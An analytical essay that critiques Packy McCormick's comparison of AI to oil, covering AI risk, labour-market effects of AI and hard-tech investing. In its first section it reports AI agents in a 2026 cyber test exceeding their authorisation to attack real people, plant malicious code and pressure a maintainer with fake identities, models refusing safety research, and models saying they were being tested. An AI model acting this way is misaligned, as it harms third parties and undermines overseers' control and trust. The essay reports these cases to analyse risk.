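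McCormick could answer that a model can get better at carrying out tasks and still want nothing. That is true, and by "agency" he means wanting. But then the safety of AI has to depend on models not wanting anything, because engineers are working to make them more able to act.

### Harm without wanting

Suppose Chad's neighbour Jim asks him for a new drug by Friday and gives him an internet connection and a bank card. Chad doesn't care about the drug, Jim or himself, but he will still make more progress if nobody interrupts him and if he has more laboratory time, which he could get by breaking into a laboratory's booking system. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The same few means are useful for many different goals, so a system can seek money, access or freedom from interference without wanting them for their own sake. Oil doesn't pose this problem because it doesn't choose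 how to get a car to its destination.

Chad is surely clever enough to know that Jim would object to a burglary. But if knowledge does not produce motives, as McCormick's own distinction implies, then knowing what people would hate does not give Chad a motive to avoid it. Developers have to train that motive in separately, and they may fail.

A real case came to light in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test of hacking ability, for which staff had given AI agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, then found that agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned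 incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

The agents in these accounts need not have wanted power. People gave them tasks, and the agents exceeded what those people had authorised. In a statement summarised in MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), the institute warned that harm can arise from such overreach as well as from deliberate misuse.

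In October AISI published a follow-up on why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued the attack. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, it attacked no less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

Some of the evidence is more favorable to McCormick. The institute deliberately made the conditions permissive, and it says no harm resulted. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two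 of the models frequently refused to take part in safety research. These refusals don't prove that the models have a private agenda, because developers train models to decline some requests, but they do fall short of McCormick's hope for a system "willing to do whatever we ask it to do".

Nate Soares would say that McCormick is also wrong about drives. Soares was the guest on *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025), an episode about the "alien drives" that may emerge from training itself, since developers grow AI systems instead of designing them part by part. Chad's upbringing leaves this possibility out. His parents only play him recordings, whereas developers now also reward models for completing tasks. A student rewarded millions of times for getting things done might well acquire habits that look like ambition. Whether today's models have such drives remains unsettled.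 The AISI incident fits that explanation, but it equally fits a model that pursued its assigned goal too literally.

### What Chad can do now

McCormick's Chad can handle almost any request if somebody in his recordings has done something similar, but people still have to deal with whatever is new. The idea comes from Chollet, who says intelligence becomes necessary when there is "change, novelty, and uncertainty". McCormick added that he had seen no evidence that AI would match human creativity any time soon.

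AI has since passed that ceiling in mathematics. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that by September 2026 mathematicians at OpenAI had directed 10,000 autonomous agents to find a "singularity" in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. This settled one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, says in Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* that the proof contains a completely new construction. In November the Riemann hypothesis was also settled with the help of AI.

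These results show that a model can produce ideas that were not in its recordings, at least where a proof can be checked, but they don't show whether it has drives of its own. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. People picked every problem, so McCormick's phrase for humanity's role, "the one who prompts", still fits, though the prompt has become a much smaller share of the work.

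Agents also work alone for longer. METR measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an agent can complete half the time. Garg, in *Software, meet your new user*, cites growth in that figure from 2 hours to 12 within a year. Radoff (2026), in *State of AI Agents and Agentic Engineering 2026*, gives 14.5 hours for February 2026, with a doubling about every four months. Some agents no longer wait for someone to start them, such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that Garg describes as always on. Clark (2026), in *Into the mist*, expects large parts of the internet to feel like Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where a human visitor finds "a hundred thousand aliens" talking to each other.

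An assistant that runs all day doesn't necessarily want anything, and normally a person installed it. But in McCormick's story, Chad's parents and neighbours hear every answer before they ask the next question, which is a safeguard he never mentions. An agent that takes hundreds of steps between instructions removes that safeguard, whether or not it wants anything.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figure depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. It is mainly evidence of ability, but leading research usually includes deciding what to try next, and McCormick had treated asking questions as a job for people. Aschenbrenner's prediction about AI researchers has a year left to run, but so far it looks better than the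 picture of a listless student. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) finds substantial support for his forecasts about technology and much less for his political ones, most of which were unfulfilled or reversed.

The part of McCormick's view that holds up is his claim that people still choose the ends. He developed it in Not Boring's *Most Human Wins* (2025) through the example of Albert Einstein and Marcel Grossmann, the mathematician who found the geometry that general relativity required. Einstein supplied the intuition and nearly a decade of drive, and McCormick argues that Einsteins become more valuable when Grossmanns are easy to come by. He acknowledged that the AI model he tried had an advantage, because it could draw on Grossmann's work instead of making the leap itself. The proofs of 2026 suggest that such leaps are becoming easier to get from AI too. The drive still comes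 from people, and Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* similarly observes that ordinary users get the most from AI only when they take the initiative to use it.

### What the oil figures measure

McCormick expects AI to do for intelligence what the postwar oil boom did for energy. He was reading *The Prize*, Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry, while he wrote the essay, and he quotes it at length. Between 1948 and 1972, American oil consumption rose from 5.8 million to 16.4 million barrels a day. Western Europe's rose from 970,000 to 14.1 million, and Japan's rose 137-fold, from 32,000 to 4.4 million. Falling prices and rising incomes reinforced each other, and people used the cheap oil to build suburbs, airlines and a plastics industry.

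This is reasonable as an economic forecast. Companies are investing heavily in discovery, competition pushes prices down, and the largest gains may go to people who think of new uses. But the figures measure how quickly a cheap and useful input spreads. They would look much the same whether or not the input was safe, so they can't help us decide whether AI resembles oil in the way that matters to Aschenbrenner.

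Oil is also an awkward choice because it has no desires, yet burning it has helped to change the planet's climate. In the same essay, McCormick describes the climate crisis as a stroke of luck that hurried the world towards new sources of energy. He also concedes that oil put people out of work and that countries fought wars over it. His comparison therefore gives no reason to think that a thing without drives can do only limited damage.

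The oil analogy isn't an argument against nationalisation either. McCormick writes that countries must control their own oil supply "by any means necessary", and many did so by taking over the industry, including Mexico in 1938 and Iran in 1951. His better arguments for private development don't depend on the analogy. He fears handing a government the most powerful tool ever made, and he thinks people who expect a machine to solve everything will let their own abilities wither. Both worries grow stronger as AI becomes more capable, so someone who thinks AI is more like a god could share them.

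The choice between oil and God also leaves out tools that are dangerous enough to restrict. McCormick's friend Matt Kaufman, of the investment firm Collaborative Fund, made this point in an email to him in July 2026. Kaufman feared that people would strip the safeguards against biological and cyber attacks from open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify), and he had some sympathy for regulating such models like weapons. People could misuse a model this way even if it had no drives of its own. McCormick had written in 2024 that the way to stop a bad person with an AI is a good person with an AI, which assumes that defenders can keep up with attackers.

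### The 2026 restatement and the bet

McCormick quotes the email in *AI is Oil, Not God*, which Not Boring published on 25 July 2026, three days before AISI discovered its incident. He writes of the 2024 essay that his belief is "unchanged since." He appears to have published no revision after the incident became public.

The new essay also argues from the behaviour of executives. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had just signed a letter supporting open-weight models, and McCormick reasons that they would not have signed if they had seen signs of AI waking up and taking over. In 2024 he similarly argued that OpenAI would hardly put its models on every new iPhone if it believed it was about to create a god. Yet he also explains, company by company, how the signatories profit from cheap models, and calls signing "a selfish act" that happens to benefit consumers. If they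 had good commercial reasons to sign anyway, their signatures are weak evidence of what they privately believe. The letter also does not declare AI harmless. In the passage quoted in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), the signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, which is a reason for openness that someone worried about AI could accept.

McCormick also often defends his view by pointing to the effects of believing it. He writes that believing AI will become God is "nihilistic" and that believing it is oil is optimistic. He worries that people who expect superintelligence will stop trying to better themselves, and that some will decide against having children. These concerns are good reasons to hope he is right, but they aren't evidence that he is.

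McCormick closes the 2024 essay with a bet, joking that if he is wrong and a superintelligence kills everyone, "you won't be around to rub it in my face". The joke has the form of an argument, but his willingness to bet doesn't show how likely extinction is, because he would gain on average whether the risk was low or high. Suppose he stakes $100 at even odds on human survival. If people survive, he wins $100, and if they don't, nobody collects. His average gain is $99 when the chance of extinction is 1 per cent and $10 when it is 90 per cent, so he should take the bet in both cases.

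A pessimist could repair the bet by asking for the money first. McCormick would pay $100 now and receive $200 in ten years if people were still here. Leaving interest aside, he would come out ahead on average only if the chance of survival were above 50%, and a smaller payout would require a higher chance. To agree on terms, he would have to say how likely he thinks the catastrophe is, and neither essay includes an estimate.

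## Cheap intelligence, jobs and the growth of hard tech

In *Intelligence Superabundance*, a Not Boring essay published on 17 April 2023, McCormick tells readers who fear for their jobs to see AI as an addition to the world's supply of intelligence rather than as a rival workforce. The essay, written a year before he compared AI to oil, compares intelligence to coal and road space. He argues that people will find uses for more intelligence because they have always been short of it. He expects them to work about as many hours as before and get far more done.

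### Roads, coal and lawyers

McCormick starts with induced demand: when people want more of something than they can get, increasing the supply increases consumption. He cites Casey Handmer, a physicist and energy entrepreneur, who estimates that Los Angeles would need about 30 times its present road space for everyone who would like to drive there. Only about 3 per cent of those people do drive, because traffic deters the rest. When the city opens a new lane, some of them start driving, and soon the road is as slow as before. McCormick grants that not everything works this way, since people would not drink ten times as much soda if the supply grew tenfold.

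He also cites the Jevons paradox, the finding that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in *The Coal Question*, published in 1865 (McCormick's essay says 1856). Better steam engines needed less coal for each job, so people used them for many more jobs and burned more coal in total.

McCormick had recently imagined "LawBots" putting lawyers out of work. The investor Sam Lessin objected that cheaper lawsuits would mean more of them, and McCormick came to agree. In about five minutes he got ChatGPT to explain how to sue a neighbour for planting trees on his land and to draft the complaint. He would never pay a lawyer for this, but many people might file a complaint if drafting it were free, and the neighbour might then hire a lawyer to fight it. McCormick suspects that many other professions will grow in the same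 way, though he admits that nobody wants ten times as many lawsuits.

### How much demand would have to grow

Suppose a firm's lawyers spend 1,000 hours a year reviewing 100 contracts, or 10 hours each, and AI cuts their part to one hour per contract. If clients still want 100 contracts reviewed, the lawyers have only 100 hours of work left. If lower prices raise demand to 500 contracts, they have 500 hours, still half of what they had before. They get back to 1,000 hours only if demand reaches 1,000 contracts. If AI does the whole review, the lawyers have no review work left, however much demand grows.

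The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Let *h* be the human hours in each contract. If the price falls in proportion to *h*, the number of contracts is proportional to *h*^(−*e*), and total human hours are proportional to *h* × *h*^(−*e*), or *h*^(1−*e*). As *h* falls, total hours rise only if *e* is greater than 1. In the example, an elasticity of 0.5 would bring the firm about 316 contracts and 316 hours of work, and an elasticity of 1.5 would bring about 3,160 of each.

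Demand has to be even more responsive if the price falls by less than the hours do. If the firm cuts its hours by nine-tenths but only halves its price, it needs ten times as many contracts, which takes an elasticity of about 3.3. The cost of the AI itself could cause such a gap. Vonng's *A price list for 2036* reports research showing that the price of AI text fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but the price of the best models barely fell because those models use more and more computing power for reasoning.

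McCormick's examples imply different elasticities. Coal consumption rose, so its elasticity was above 1, while soda's is well below 1. He also cites Marchetti's constant, the observation that people have spent about an hour a day travelling since Neolithic times and go farther when transport gets faster. That implies an elasticity of exactly 1, the value that matches his forecast of unchanged working hours. He never says which example legal work resembles, and the elasticity probably varies by occupation.

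A strong response in demand may also fade. Drivers in Los Angeles would fill new lanes only until the city had about 30 times as many. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* describes a similar turning point in automation: companies use machines to make more with the same workers until customers get little from the extra output, and then to make the same amount with fewer workers. McCormick answers by quoting Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who said that customers are "divinely discontent" and always come to expect more. This is more convincing for the economy as a whole than for any one trade, because people who save money on legal contracts may spend it on holidays instead of more legal work.

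### Coal or horses

Even unlimited demand for intelligence would not ensure that people supply it. DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey, who tells workers to ask whether they are coal or a horse. American farms used about 26.5 million horses and other equines in 1915 and 700,000 a century later. Farmers still wanted pulling power but got it from engines.

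McCormick tells the same story from the car maker's side in *Everything is Technology*, a May 2025 essay, to show how quickly a better product can replace an old one. He describes two photographs of the Easter parade on New York's Fifth Avenue, one from 1900 with a single car among the carriages and one from 1913 with a single carriage among the cars. In *Intelligence Superabundance* he assumes that people will not be replaced in the same way, so his argument needs the further premise that they will stay necessary to the work.

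Others who cite Jevons rely on that premise too. Willison (2025) quotes Aaron Levie, who predicts that most AI use will go to things workers don't do today, such as reviewing contracts nobody would otherwise have reviewed. He may well be right about how much AI people will use, but they could use a great deal of it without hiring anyone. a16z's *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* observes that cheap fossil fuels did more than put whalers and woodchoppers out of business, but those workers still lost their livelihoods.

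The comparison with horses also has limits, because people can change trades, own shares and vote, and they often want another person to look after them or answer for a decision. Sometimes the law requires a human. A reader of *Intelligence Superabundance* commented that big lawsuits can involve hundreds of thousands of documents, which lawyers check for about $25 an hour. He wrote that AI could do this easily but the rules require human review, and he blamed the American Bar Association for protecting its members. If he is right, those jobs have survived because of the kind of regulation McCormick usually opposes.

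### What the employment figures show

The best-known 2025 studies of AI's effect on jobs have conflicting results. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to compare employment across occupations according to how much of the work AI can do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

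In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either in any of 11 exposed occupations and could rule out average changes of more than about 1 per cent.

The Danish result is reassuring, but it hardly tests McCormick's theory, because chatbots saved their users only about 3 per cent of their working time. Demand barely had to grow to keep everyone busy. The American result is closer to the contracts example, because junior staff do much of the routine work that AI takes over first. But it could partly reflect other changes in hiring, and it covers only one age group.

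Both studies also predate the agents of 2026, which can work alone for hours. Software engineering has changed quickly since then. Noahpinion writes that companies could still judge engineers by the quality of their code in 2025, but that this no longer worked in 2026 because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had taken over so much of the coding. Companies still employ software engineers but are less sure what to hire them for.

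### What is left for people

McCormick addressed the missing premise in January 2025 in Not Boring's *Most Human Wins*, his essay about Einstein and Grossmann. He argues that AI makes particular skills cheap, but not people. In his comparison, mathematical talent like Grossmann's used to be as rare as rhodium (over $20,000 an ounce) and is becoming as common as chlorine (8 cents a kilogram), which makes Einstein's gift for asking the right question more valuable.

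This is sound economics for things that are used together, such as questions and answers. It also means that people who sell answers for a living lose income, and McCormick admits that the news is very good or very bad "depending on your skills and aspirations". In the contracts example, a lawyer who decides which deals a client should make may prosper while one who checks the clauses does not. McCormick then asks what people would be if AI replaced Einstein too. He answers that the point of economic life is "novel human experience, relations, and love". This is a good account of what people live for, but it does not explain who would pay them.

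By 2026 McCormick had mostly turned to the question of what people are for. In *Riding the Leopard*, the text of a talk he gave on 6 May, McCormick (2026) assumes that companies will keep growing and that machines will do more and more. He proposes that people are here to add to the variety and depth of what the universe experiences, so each person has a duty to be different from everyone else. This is a personal philosophy rather than a labour-market forecast, and its sources include the Upanishads, Viktor Frankl, a professor's 73 high-dose LSD sessions and a podcast about telepathic children.

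One of McCormick's remarks in the talk bears on jobs. He says AI laboratories pay large sums for new information because models get worse when developers train them on the same old material. Unusual people might therefore have something to sell, although he doesn't estimate how many could make a living this way.

A society in which most people had meaning but no wages could still go badly. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that AI that can replace labour would make people less important to production than factories and data centres. Society would then have less incentive to care about people, and those already in power would become harder to dislodge. The economist Tyler Cowen expects people to be busy for a long time. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, he says that they will have to rebuild all their institutions, a task so large that they will be "drenched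 in meaning". If he is right, the transition will create a vast amount of work, though he is describing a period of adjustment rather than a permanent need for labour.

### Wages as a market

As an investor, McCormick sees human wages as something technology companies can compete for. In *Tech is Going to Get Much Bigger*, from November 2023, he estimates that workers worldwide earn about $45 trillion a year. Until now no company could sell a substitute for most of that work, but he thinks one will soon be able to sell "lawyers as-a-service". He writes that the money AI and robots earn goes to whoever sells them, while people keep their own earnings.

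In the same essay he repeats that AI won't replace the need for human workers. Both claims can be true only if total spending on work grows. If the sellers of AI earn $9 trillion a year, people will still earn their $45 trillion only if customers spend $54 trillion on human and machine work combined.

McCormick relies on the Jevons paradox for that growth, but there is a better argument for it. If AI did $9 trillion worth of today's work for $1 trillion, customers would have $8 trillion left to spend on other things. Past automation created many jobs this way, in trades far from the ones it disrupted. AI would do the same as long as those other things still needed human labour, so this argument also depends on the original premise. McCormick expects more fulfilling work after a transition, with a gap between those who adapt quickly and those who don't, but he doesn't discuss the disruption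 itself in the essay.

### From software back to factories

McCormick divides the history of the technology industry into a hardware era that ended in the 1970s, a software era since then, and a coming era that combines the two. Isaiah Taylor, who founded the nuclear company Valar Atomics, told him that every physical product comes down to energy, intelligence and dexterity. McCormick thinks that AI, robots and new power sources will make all three cheap, so that start-ups that build physical products, often called hard tech companies, can take over industries that software never changed much.

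McCormick's stricter test for these companies, in *Techno-Industrial Revolution*, is that they must make something for less than established firms can, in a way those firms can't copy. He argues that Uber and Airbnb fail it because they moved profits around without making rides or rooms cheaper. He takes his models from older industries. Aluminium cost $17 a pound before a new smelting process arrived in the 1880s, and 20 cents by 1930. Andrew Carnegie cut the cost of a ton of steel from about $56 to $11.50, a fall of nearly 80 per cent (McCormick says 72), and builders used the cheap steel for railways and skyscrapers.

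One of McCormick's modern examples, Solugen, makes chemicals from sugar with enzymes. Its first plant brought in over $100 million a year at margins of about 60 per cent. Another, the weapons maker Anduril, hopes for margins of 40 to 50 per cent, compared with 8 to 12 per cent at older defence contractors. Monumental Labs, a much younger company, uses robots to carve stone. Labour makes up 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of building in stone, so AI could make a large difference there, but most of the saving would come from stonemasons' wages.

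In *Vertical Integrators* (2024), McCormick gives that name to the most promising of these firms, which combine several proven technologies and control the whole system themselves. Base Power, for instance, buys battery cells from whoever makes them best, but it assembles the packs, installs them in homes, trades the electricity and sells power to the household. Base is betting that it can fit existing parts together more cheaply than a utility can, while a "deep tech" company would be betting on a new kind of cell.

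McCormick's small fund has backed several such companies. O'Shea lists Varda, which manufactures in orbit; Hadrian, which automates the machining of parts; Fuse, a fusion company; and Earth AI, which searches for minerals. In September 2024, Hadrian was on course for $30 million in revenue that year, roughly its third in business.

Tesla is his favourite evidence that such firms can outgrow whole industries. At the end of 2003 the world's twelve largest carmakers were worth about $450 billion together, and by May 2025 Tesla alone was worth nearly $1 trillion. But a share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and much of Tesla's value depended on robots and driverless taxis that it had yet to sell widely. He also chose Tesla because it succeeded, so the example doesn't show how often such firms do.

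### What could stop it

McCormick is unusually frank about how these companies fail. The third part of *Vertical Integrators* opens with Katerra, which raised over $2 billion to build houses in factories and shut down in 2021. He relies on an account by Brian Potter, a former employee who now writes the newsletter Construction Physics. Katerra controlled design, materials and construction, as McCormick recommends. It spent about $100 million on a factory able to make a tenth of the world's cross-laminated timber, then often had to drop the material from its plans because it was too expensive. McCormick concludes that Katerra tried to do too much before it had a product people would buy. A company with 15 departments has 105 pairs of departments to coordinate, and it can't change direction as easily as a software firm.

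Such companies also need a lot of money before they have any sales. In *Chaos is a Ladder*, from spring 2025, McCormick reports that more than 60 per cent of the venture funds started in 2019 had returned no cash to their investors, who therefore had less to put into new funds. He still thinks disruption in world trade makes this an ideal time to back start-ups, and acknowledges that he would like to raise money himself.

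He believes that investors undervalue these firms. In the fourth part of *Vertical Integrators*, he judges a company by the size of the prize, the quality of the plan and the probability that the team can carry it out. If the prize is worth $100 billion and the plan is good, a company with a 1 per cent chance of success is worth $1 billion today, and one with a 3 per cent chance is worth $3 billion. Nobody can measure that difference in a young company, and McCormick says the judgement depends on recognising an excellent founder. His formula explains why investors might misprice these firms badly, but the prices could as easily be too high as too low.

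Permits can be as hard to get as money. Nuclear companies spend years and at least tens of millions of dollars dealing with regulators, and Monumental Labs would need new building codes before it could put up whole buildings in reinforced stone. McCormick also assumes cheap energy, though he expects energy start-ups to take decades to displace the fossil fuel giants. Until they do, data centres and automated factories will compete for the same electricity. Robots may be slow to arrive too. McCormick told The OSVerse that a robotics company he had written with expects robots to improve in small steps as they collect data, rather than suddenly becoming able to do everything.

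Even if the technology works, the profits may not go to the new companies. Established manufacturers can buy AI and robots too, and they already have customers and suppliers. McCormick himself describes how General Electric bet on direct current, lost to alternating current, then adopted it and stayed ahead of the company that had championed it. He also imagines a factory that triples its output and earns 25 times the profit, since its rent and machines cost the same as before. That works for one factory, but if its competitors triple their output as well, prices will fall. One of his readers made this objection to Solugen's 60 per cent margins, writing that customers would gain from cheap chemicals but the companies would be worth far less than McCormick implied.

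### What he takes from Progress Studies

McCormick reads Handmer and Potter, among others, on infrastructure and industry. Much of their work overlaps with Progress Studies, a movement of writers and researchers who study what causes technological and economic progress and how to speed it up. McCormick adapted the title of *Intelligence Superabundance* from *Energy Superabundance*, his favourite piece on its subject. In it, Eli Dourado and Austin Vernon imagine what almost free energy could make possible, including flying cars, vertical farms and desalinated water.

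The analogy with energy is weaker than the similar titles suggest. Cheap energy usually makes people's labour more productive because they still have to decide how to use it and organise the work, but cheap intelligence can do some of that deciding and organising as well.

Dourado himself was less sure that AI would transform the economy. In his January 2023 essay *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, he argued that regulation and other obstacles limit growth in housing, energy, transport and health care, all very large industries, more than any shortage of intelligence does. McCormick expects cheap intelligence to help start-ups break into these industries, but Dourado's argument implies that governments would have to remove the obstacles first.

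McCormick draws on these writers for what he says about power, roads and buildings, not about the safety of advanced AI. A reader can accept Handmer's traffic figures or Potter's account of Katerra and still think superintelligence would be too dangerous to build.
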